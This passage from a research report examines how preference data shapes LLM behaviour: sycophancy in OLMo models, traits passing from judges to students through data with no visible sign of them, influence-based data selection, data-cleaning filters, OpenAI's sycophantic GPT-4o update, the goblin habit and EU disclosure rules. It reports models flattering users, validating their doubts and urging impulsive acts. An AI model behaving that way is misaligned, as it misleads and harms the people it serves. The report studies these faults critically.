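| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

A curve like this doesn't prove that the signal is diffuse. If a few thousand pairs caused the whole effect, every random subset would contain its share of them, and sycophancy would also rise steadily. The better evidence is that two quite different rankings failed to find such pairs. Blank and colleagues did not try influence functions, so a better ranking might exist.

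They also infer from the curve that a developer could remove over 70% of the dataset without affecting sycophancy, because 75,000 pairs are enough to match the official DPO model. That holds only if all the remaining pairs are delta-learning pairs. A random sample of 75,000 pairs from the full dataset would include about 36,000 of them, so the sycophancy rate would probably be lower.

Filtering the data reduced sycophancy only about as much as it reduced learning in general, much like lowering the learning rate, so Fel and colleagues changed the training instead. They added a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the model's preference for the chosen response depended on a direction in its activations that represents sycophancy. With the data unchanged, OLMo 3 kept the benchmark gains of DPO while its sycophancy stayed close to the level of the SFT checkpoint. The method also worked on OLMo 2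 13B and OLMo 3 32B. So the student doesn't have to become more sycophantic to become more capable. The result doesn't show which difference between the teachers made it more sycophantic.

### Hidden traits of judges and annotators

Fel and colleagues describe what happened to OLMo 3 as subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that contains no visible sign of it. In the original experiments, student models picked up a teacher model's preferences from sequences of numbers. This kind of transfer seems to need closely related models. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests whether a student picks up a judge's liking for cats, lions or pandas from the judge's choices between number sequences. The judge and student are copies of the same model because earlier work had found stronger effects with that setup. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge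 passed on a trait through its scores alone, but the transfer could not be detected when the judge was built on a different model or from different data.

The teachers in OLMo 3's data were Qwen models, and the effect appeared in both OLMo and Llama students. Because the effect transfers across model families, it probably depends on something in the responses that any model can learn from, even if judges and probes don't detect it. A general difference in ability or responsiveness explains this better than a hidden code does.

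A judge can also influence a student openly, through its rubric, as in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Human annotators might pass on traits in the same way as teachers and judges. A small experiment, published only as a forum post, tested this with PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO, each on about 600 pairs rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico, using only conversations on neutral topics. They compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with the answers given by people in each country.

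No model reliably matched its own annotators' country better than the other models did. All four came closest to American and British opinion, and the British-trained model was slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean-trained one. The American and British models differed slightly in style. For example, one used more colons and the other more question marks. A classifier used to tell their writing apart was right 52.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing given its margin of error.

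This is weak evidence that annotators' opinions don't transfer. In the OLMo 3 experiments, 10,000 pairs raised sycophancy by less than 2 points, even though the teachers differed enormously. An effect of similar strength would be undetectable with 600 pairs. The four groups also rated different conversations, so a positive result would have been hard to attribute to the annotators. A stronger test would have large groups from two countries label the same responses.

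### Whole datasets in open training projects

Developers of open models have compared entire preference datasets for years, mostly by benchmark scores. By 2024, the standard method was to collect responses from many strong models and have a GPT model grade them. Tülu 3 used 271,000 prompts and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced everything else. One small model wrote the chosen responses, and an even smaller one wrote the rejected responses.

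| Starting model | Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | None | 57.2 |
| | Official Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | None | 50.0 |
| | Official OLMo 2 data | 54.8 |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 55.0 |

The pairs labelled by model size did as well as the official data in both projects. The choice of judge mattered little. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the best of these datasets, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and the resulting model scored 62.9. The RLHF Book slides *from research to practice* illustrate why the pairing matters. On school mathematics problems, Tülu 3 dropped from 76.0% to 70.3% after training to imitate the 3B Llama model, but rose to 81.5% after training to prefer that model's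 responses to those of the 1B model.

Geng and colleagues also tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student's average score rose with the gap in quality between the teachers, up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than it was without preference training. The researchers suspect that when both responses are much better than the student's own, training the student against the rejected one teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

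Later results are weaker. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average gains of less than 1% from single pairs of teachers, for students that include Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Those models had already completed their post-training, which may explain part of the gap. Geng and colleagues likewise gained only about half a point to one point with fully post-trained Llama models. But delta pairs also underperformed with the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, on prompts designed for it, so the benefit seems to depend on more than the student's stage of training.

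None of the 11 benchmarks tests whether a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure. In the Tülu experiment by Blank and colleagues, the official data and the Qwen3 pairs led to almost the same MMLU accuracy, 57.5% and 58.5%, but to sycophancy rates of 7% and 27%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had a slight reason to pick the Qwen3 pairs.

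## Choosing preference data by attribution score

Retraining on each candidate source gives good evidence, but a developer who wants the best pairs out of 50,000 can't train a model to test each one. With attribution, the developer can instead score every pair once and train only on those with good scores. This is valuation, so the selected data should be judged by whether it trains a better model. It should beat a random selection of the same size, because training on less data can itself change the result. To justify the extra computation, it should also beat filters that need no attribution, such as using a reward model to flag labels that look wrong.

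### Why the top of the ranking misleads

The obvious rule is to train on the pairs with the most helpful influence scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from several models. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 target pairs and 300 test pairs, and trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs (passes over the data). After each epoch, they computed every training pair's influence on the target set, treating the Hessian as the identity matrix. They then split the pairs into three equal groups by score and continued training from that epoch's checkpoint on each group separately.

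The least helpful third raised the model's loss on the test pairs and pushed its average margin in favour of the chosen responses below zero. The middle third lowered the loss steadily. The most helpful third lowered it at first, but the loss later went back up, even though the average margin kept growing.

The average loss normally falls as the average margin rises, but both can rise when a few pairs pull up the average margin. Suppose a model has a margin of 0.5 on each of ten test pairs, for an average loss of 0.47. After more training, it has a margin of 8 on two of them and −0.5 on the other eight. The average margin has risen to 1.2, but the average loss has also risen, to 0.78, because the loss on a pair can't fall below zero however large its margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top third made the model overfit to a narrow set of preferences. The pattern was the same when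 the groups overlapped and each held 60% of the pairs.

Their remedy, the truncated influence function, drops both ends of the ranking. It keeps pair $i$ only if

$$\delta_{\text{small}} < \text{IF}_i < \delta_{\text{large}}$$

where $\text{IF}_i$ is the influence score with the opposite sign to the one used so far, so that high values mean helpful pairs, and the two $\delta$s are cut-offs.

The reason the middle works best is less clear. Zhang and colleagues blame the target set, whose labels reflect the annotators' subjective judgements, and show mathematically that noise in those labels makes the top of the ranking less reliable. But this only shows that the top pairs are worse than they would be with a clean target set, and a higher score would still usually mean a better pair. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the target pairs, so any bias the two shared should have made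 the top third look good. A simpler explanation is that influence scores predict only the effect of a small change. Training on the top third alone helped at first, as the scores predicted, and did harm only when prolonged.

### LossDiff and IRM

Scoring those 5,000 pairs with Llama-3.2-1B took almost ten hours on an H100 processor, even without a Hessian to invert. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need no gradients. One of them, LossDiff, uses a second version of the model, with parameters $\theta_{\text{val}}$, which they train on the target set:

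$$\text{LossDiff}_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

A high value means that training on the target set also taught the model to rank pair $i$ correctly. If that training consisted of a single gradient step of size $\eta$, then $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, and a first-order approximation gives

$$\text{LossDiff}_i \approx \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

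This is $\text{IF}_i$ multiplied by a constant. Training the real second model takes many steps, so the match is less exact, but for Qwen3-0.6B the correlation between LossDiff and influence was 0.77 early in training.

The other substitute is the implicit reward margin (IRM), which doesn't use the target set at all:

$$\text{IRM}_i = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the DPO score, so IRM measures how strongly the model already prefers the chosen response. For Llama-3.2-1B, IRM's correlation with influence was 0.67 early in training, which is surprising because a DPO gradient shrinks as this margin grows. A large margin at that stage probably means that the pair agrees with what the model has learned from other pairs, so training on it also helps with the target pairs. By the fifth epoch the correlation had dropped to 0.06, perhaps because the shrinking gradients then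 outweighed this effect.

The final rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. A developer trains the model briefly on all the data, trains the second model on the target set, scores the pairs, then trains for longer on the selected pairs. Scoring the 5,000 pairs took five minutes, not counting the time to train the second model.

LossDiff-IRM's selections overlapped with those of exact influence by 66% to 78%, but two random selections that each keep 64% of the data would already be expected to overlap by 64%. A training test is more convincing. Pythia-410M beat its own SFT checkpoint in 86.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts after training on pairs chosen by exact influence, and in 85.2% after training on pairs chosen by LossDiff-IRM.

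### Win rates on five models

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 target pairs. They trained five models with DPO and with SLiC, another method that learns from the contrast between two responses. The table gives the DPO models' win rates against the SFT checkpoint on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, as percentages. Language models judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win.

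| Model | Pairs kept | All pairs | Random selection | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

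LossDiff-IRM beats the full dataset by 8 to 12 points on every model, and random selection by even more in some cases. The paper's headline figures look larger because they are relative. Its average gain of 11.42% for Llama-3.1-8B over four benchmarks amounts to about 8.8 percentage points. (For Qwen3-8B the text gives 15.14%, but the results in the paper's own table work out at about 11.2%.)

The advantage over the reward-model filter is smaller, at 2 to 6 points. This filter keeps the pairs with the largest difference in reward between the two responses, and it achieves 40% to 70% of the gain over the full dataset. The reward model was an old one with only 1.4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have reduced the advantage further. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs of their own rule but made the other filters keep the same share of the data, which may not have been the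 best share for them.

LossDiff-IRM had mixed results against more elaborate methods. It won all four benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B but only Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B. A filter that combines a reward model's scores with the model's own margins was slightly ahead on the UltraFeedback test prompts. RS-DPO, which writes new responses with the SFT checkpoint and pairs them up using a reward model, won on AlpacaEval (74.1% to 71.5%) and on Vicuna-Bench, which has just 80 questions.

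### Pruning a set of summaries

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) is a smaller study that tests influence scores on a reward model, using them only to remove harmful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used TL;DR, a public dataset in which crowd workers compared two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and left out the text being summarised. The reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, could therefore learn what a good summary looks like but not how to tell whether it is accurate.

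They kept the curvature that Zhang and colleagues ignored, using the conjugate gradient method to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a target gradient iteratively, without inverting the Hessian. They then averaged each training pair's influence over 100 target pairs, removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained.

Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5% over training on all of them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias acknowledge that this gain is not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about 3 points. They report that removing 10% by influence did better than removing 10% at random or by gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian. But influence and gradient similarity largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so removing either selection should have had much the same effect,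 and some of the difference in their results is probably noise.

The scores were much more effective for damaging the reward model than for improving it. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while using the influence ranking reduced it only to about 56%. Gradients evidently contain information about which pairs matter, but using it didn't reliably improve the model here. The study didn't compare influence with a language model judge or an existing reward model, the filters a developer would be most likely to use instead.

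Influence can also help to choose which data to add. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, combine influence with the reward models' uncertainty to select rollouts, which they relabel and use to train the reward models further. They collect no new human preferences and report better results than earlier methods.

### Thirteen filters that use no influence scores

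Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. None of them uses influence, so the results show what attribution has to compete with. The methods fall into a few families:

- GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if it prefers the rejected one.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, flag the pairs with the smallest average gap between chosen and rejected.
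- Six public reward models vote on each label, with a pair flagged either by a majority or only if all six disagree with the label.
- Simple measures of the text pick out pairs with complex or varied prompts, or measure how much the prompt helps a language model to predict the response.

For most of these, Yeh and Li tried both removing the flagged pairs and swapping their labels. They cleaned four datasets, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. Cleaning therefore affected both stages, and the results don't show which one benefited. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the final responses. The table shows its average scores for some of the methods.

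| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, removed | Majority vote, swapped | All six agree, removed | GPT-4o, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gives the highest average reward of the 13 methods on all four datasets. Removal also beats swapping in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both. To find out why, they read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so swapping the label doesn't help. Swapping worked on the Chatbot Arena votes because the problem there was the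 label.

Which method ranks first depends on the measure. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare 200 responses from each model trained on cleaned data with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, and counted how often the cleaned-data model won or tied. By this measure, majority voting ranked first only on HelpSteer2. Selecting complex prompts ranked first on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, and two other methods tied for first on UltraFeedback. One possible reason for the difference is that reward models score responses similarly, so data chosen by six of them would tend to lead to high scores from a seventh.

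The PKU-SafeRLHF row also suggests that the individual scores are unreliable. The pairs that all six models reject are a subset of those that a majority rejects. Removing the subset cut the reward by almost half, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Data quality seems unlikely to explain both results. The benchmark's tables give one score per setting, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs.

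Yeh and Li tested only two methods, majority voting and selecting complex prompts, with other training objectives and base models. Removing data by majority vote raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases, across eight objectives, including DPO, and four datasets. It beat selecting complex prompts in only 20 of those cases, so its advantage over no cleaning is much more stable than its rank among the methods. The ranking of the other 11 methods under a different objective is unknown.

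### Can another developer reuse the scores?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair that helps one model may harm another. If so, a developer can't reuse a list of good pairs from somebody else's audit. Their main direct evidence, which is fairly thin, is that their rule selects different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. But the rule ranks pairs relative to one another, so a pair that it leaves out may still help a little. Showing that a pair harms one model and helps another would require training both models with and without that pair or a group of similar pairs. A simpler test, which they did not report doing, would be to train each model on the pairs selected for the other.

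For their benchmark, Yeh and Li trained five base models on the same cleaned data. Removing pairs by majority vote raised the average reward for all five models on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, and for three on UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer2 it raised the reward by 0.33 for Llama-3-8B but lowered it by 0.31 for phi-2, although differences of that size could be due to chance. Some pairs seem to be bad for nearly every model, while the value of others may well depend on which model is trained on them.

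Some audit findings can therefore be reused more widely than others. A description of the labels, such as a preference for lists, stays true whatever model a developer trains. A filter for broken prompts and obviously wrong labels will probably work for other models too. An influence ranking is much less portable, and may go out of date even for the same model, as the collapse in the correlation between IRM and influence suggests. Developers who want such a ranking should expect to recompute it for each new base model. *PRISM* (2026), a selection method unrelated to the dataset of that name, makes selection depend even more on the model by using the model's own preferences to weight each target example.

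### Choosing the best chosen responses

A rival rule selects pairs by the quality of the chosen response and needs no attribution. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that this quality matters most and that the quality of the rejected response has much less effect. They started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the five responses, and the researchers then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, averaged over three training runs. The SFT checkpoint scored 12.7.

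| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response adds almost 11 points, while making the rejected response worse adds about 3. In the upper rows, the gap between the two responses grows as the chosen one improves, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. Even supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, with no rejected responses, reached 35.8.

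The GPT-4 and reward-model filters used by Zhang and colleagues both selected pairs by the gap in scores. If Pan and colleagues are right, that gap is the less important property. Nobody has yet compared LossDiff-IRM with a filter that keeps the pairs with the best chosen responses.

Pan and colleagues also say that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses it learns from. Their own theory doesn't support such a limit. They derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

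$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as likely under $\pi_w$ as under $\pi_l$ has its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, relative to one that is equally likely under both. Real training stops well short of this minimum, but the formula predicts that the model will amplify the differences between chosen and rejected responses rather than imitate the chosen ones. This is consistent with the behaviour of the model that learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, and with the gains that Geng and colleagues got from chosen responses written by weak models.

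The rule is therefore a good guide to general quality when a developer can get better responses, but not to everything a model learns. In OLMo 3, for example, most of the rise in sycophancy depended on the contrast with the rejected responses. The rule also involves judgement, since "quality" here means the score of a particular reward model.

### What selection can damage

Filters tend to treat minority preferences as mistakes. Suppose that annotators compare lists with prose and choose the list 82% of the time. A reward model trained on all their labels would learn to score lists about 1.5 higher, which reproduces the split. A majority vote of reward models that score lists higher would flag the other 18% of labels as errors, and so would influence scores if most of the target set also favoured lists. Once the filter removes those pairs, nothing in the data limits the preference for lists,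 and training keeps widening the score gap.

Yeh and Li could not measure how often this happens, because nobody knows which labels in their datasets are wrong. They point out that you can't tell from better results after cleaning how many good pairs a method removed. To find out, annotators would have to review a sample of the removed pairs, and they should preferably include people from the group whose preferences the filter might have removed.

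Selection can also overfit the target set. Dropping the top-scoring pairs reduces this risk, but a developer can reintroduce it by choosing the cut-offs that do best on the final benchmarks. The target set does not need to be perfect, though. When Zhang and colleagues added target pairs from other datasets, the results changed little and in no consistent direction.

The most serious damage may be to behaviour that nobody measures. When Pan and colleagues trained on prompts from the Open Assistant 2 dataset, pairing the best responses with the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 20.9 but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 74.3 to 72.3. With low-quality chosen responses, the IFEval score fell to 66.5, while the AlpacaEval 2 score still rose to 15.2. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have considered both datasets improvements.

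None of the four benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used was designed to test sycophancy or unsafe compliance, so the data they selected could have made either worse without lowering the reported results. Adding examples of such behaviours to the target set would help with those the developer has thought of. To catch others, the developer has to run a wider set of tests on the trained model.

### Improving an average and assigning blame

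A score can be useful for selecting data even if it is wrong about many of the pairs. Suppose that a score has a correlation of 0.4 with the true value of each pair, roughly what EK-FAC achieved on OLMo 3, and that both are normally distributed. Dropping the lower-scoring half would raise the average value of the remaining pairs by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a useful gain, yet 37% of the dropped pairs would be better than average. Selection still works because correct decisions outnumber these mistakes, but it would be unfair to blame an annotator on the basis of one such score.

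Zhang and colleagues found that selection can work even when many labels in the target set are wrong. They swapped 40% of the target labels and selected pairs again. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the new selection won 80.4% of comparisons, compared with 78.4% after training on the full dataset and 87.1% with the original target labels. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 68.4%, 63.9% and 71.5%. With 60% of its labels still right, the target set pointed in a useful direction on average, but it was too inaccurate to serve as a record of which preferences were good.

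Adding up scores by source removes only the part of this error that varies at random from pair to pair. If scores tend to be too low for long responses and one teacher model is wordier than the others, every pair from that teacher gets a similar penalty. With 20,000 pairs, the teacher's average will be statistically precise but still too low. Even an accurate low average may only mean that other sources are better. The pairs dropped by Zhang and colleagues' rule were worth leaving out because the rest were better, but Llama-3.1-8B trained on the dropped pairs alone still beat its SFT checkpoint, the model before preference training, in 61.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

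## Deployed models: what developers report and what outsiders can check

Researchers could test explanations for OLMo's faults because they could train the model needed for comparison themselves. Only the developer can do that for a commercial assistant, so the public usually has to rely on the developer's blog posts. OpenAI has published explanations for two faults in its models, with much better evidence for one than for the other.

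### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

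OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal it trains on, but gave no data and said little about what had changed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part",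 which is much weaker than saying that the thumbs ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic.

Outsiders also can't tell how much OpenAI's use of ratings changed in April. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought the company had added a reward based on thumbs data for the first time and that any use of thumbs-up data was risky. But OpenAI's first post described the ratings as a normal part of training, so the company may have used them in some other way before.

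### Changes that do harm only together

OpenAI wrote that its reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour. It did not explain how it combines them, but the simplest way is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k(x,y)$ is the score that signal $k$ gives to response $y$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one. A developer wants to add two signals, each with a weight of 0.2, and both score the flattering response 2 points higher.

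| Signals in use | Candid response's lead in total reward |
|---|---|
| Primary only | +1.0 |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4 |
| Primary and both new signals | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 |

The reward favours flattery only when both new signals are present, so each looks safe when the developer tests it alone. Removing either one fixes the fault, so leave-one-out would attribute the whole fault to each signal, whereas it attributed almost none of the effect to either of the overlapping datasets A and B. So even if OpenAI had shown that the sycophancy disappears without the thumbs signal, that would not have proved the signal was the only cause.

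The sum also helps to distinguish weakening the primary signal from rewarding flattery. A new signal that scored both responses equally would shrink the candid response's lead but not reverse it. If OpenAI's rewards work roughly like this, something must also have favoured flattery. The ratings are an obvious candidate, and Meta's study of sycophancy makes both ratings and memory plausible contributors, but neither company has published a test of their effects in this update.

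### The test OpenAI did not report

Restoring the previous model undid every change at once, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem but doesn't show which part of it did. OpenAI wrote that it tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it probably had models trained with individual changes. It could have measured sycophancy in those models, and in one trained with everything except the thumbs signal. It could also have trained a model with the ratings shuffled among the responses, which would have kept the signal's weight but removed any preference for flattery. OpenAI reported none of these tests, nor any sycophancy rate from before or after the update.

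OpenAI may have launched the sycophantic model partly because it had no way of tracking sycophancy before deployment. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but its other evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new model, looked good. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B tests were unlikely to expose a bias in the ratings. Target sets that share the annotators' bias are also unlikely to expose it.

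### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained why the company's models had started to put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. The investigation had three main steps.

1. OpenAI looked at where the word occurred. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.
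2. It compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other rollouts from the same task. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.
3. It tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training.

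Comparing rollouts audits a reward signal much as one would audit preference labels. It holds the task constant, which most comparisons between preference datasets don't do. The evidence that the habit spread is weaker, because some other change in training could have increased mentions of goblins everywhere. OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop in which rewarded rollouts became supervised training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised data.

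OpenAI's fixes don't establish what caused the goblin mentions. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often, but this changed the model's prompts and not its training. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI reported no results from a model trained without the reward. Because it changed the reward and the data together, a later drop in mentions wouldn't show which change caused it.

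This attribution is still much better supported than the one for the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI compared rewards on responses to the same tasks and published the result. The behaviour was also easier to trace than excessive agreeableness, which no text search can fully detect. A search can find every mention of a goblin, as it could find every "QZXBT" in the planted-trigger experiment.

### What an auditor would need

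To repeat a retraining test, an outside auditor needs almost everything the developer had.

| Requirement | Purpose | OLMo 2 | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs or ratings | Removing or replacing the suspected source | Public | Not public |
| Origin labels | Knowing which items belong to the source | Public for the models that wrote the responses | Not public |
| Checkpoint from before preference training | Starting from the same model | Public | Not public |
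| Training code and settings, including reward weights | Keeping everything else the same | Public | Not public |
| Compute | Several runs for each comparison | Feasible for a small team with a 7-billion-parameter model | Probably feasible only for a large organisation |

The studies of unsafe compliance and sycophancy in OLMo depended on all five. Open data is not always enough, because Tülu 3's preference pairs lack some of the origin labels.

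An auditor could check a closed developer's claim without seeing the data. The developer could train one version of the model with the suspected source and one without it, then let the auditor test both on its own prompts. The auditor would have to trust that the two versions differed only in that source, though somebody inside the company could check this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. She argues that access alone is not enough, because developers also make decisions, such as when to stop testing, that they don't have to disclose as decisions.

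### What the EU requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using a mandatory template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then, such as GPT-4o, have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

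The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment. Three of its sections could apply to preference data. The table compares them with the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Type of data | What the provider must state | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
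|---|---|---|
| User data | Whether it trained on interactions with the model or with its other products, and which products | No for the model; yes for other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data, including AI feedback | The names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, and information about any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
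| Other data, including commissioned human labels and human data for reinforcement learning | A description in words | OpenAI and its vendors create data for many tasks, for example with experienced professionals |

OpenAI did not mention ratings or preference pairs anywhere in the summary. The template hardly requires it to, and for several reasons even a full and honest answer would be too vague to support attribution to a source:

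- Providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources, only the total amount of text, images and so on in very broad ranges. For text, the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). At 2,000 tokens per pair, OLMo 3's entire preference dataset would make up about 0.005% of that.
- They must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. A developer of a large model could use Anthropic-HH without naming it.
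- AI feedback counts as synthetic data, but using a model to clean data does not. A judge that only discards pairs would probably not have to appear.
- Providers update the summary every six months, or sooner if new data changes it materially. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted less than a week, and a change in the weight of a reward signal isn't new data at all.

The summaries can still provide leads. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had the goblin habit, and both generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, so an outsider has a reason to check whether Astra has it too. Finding the habit there wouldn't prove that it came from this data.

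The European Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and deliberately protected the details of how companies curate data as trade secrets, so it would be unfair to judge the template only by how well it supports attribution. But many summaries also fall short of helping people exercise their rights. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Open developers seem to do better. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, Hugging Face and other open-source providers published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions.

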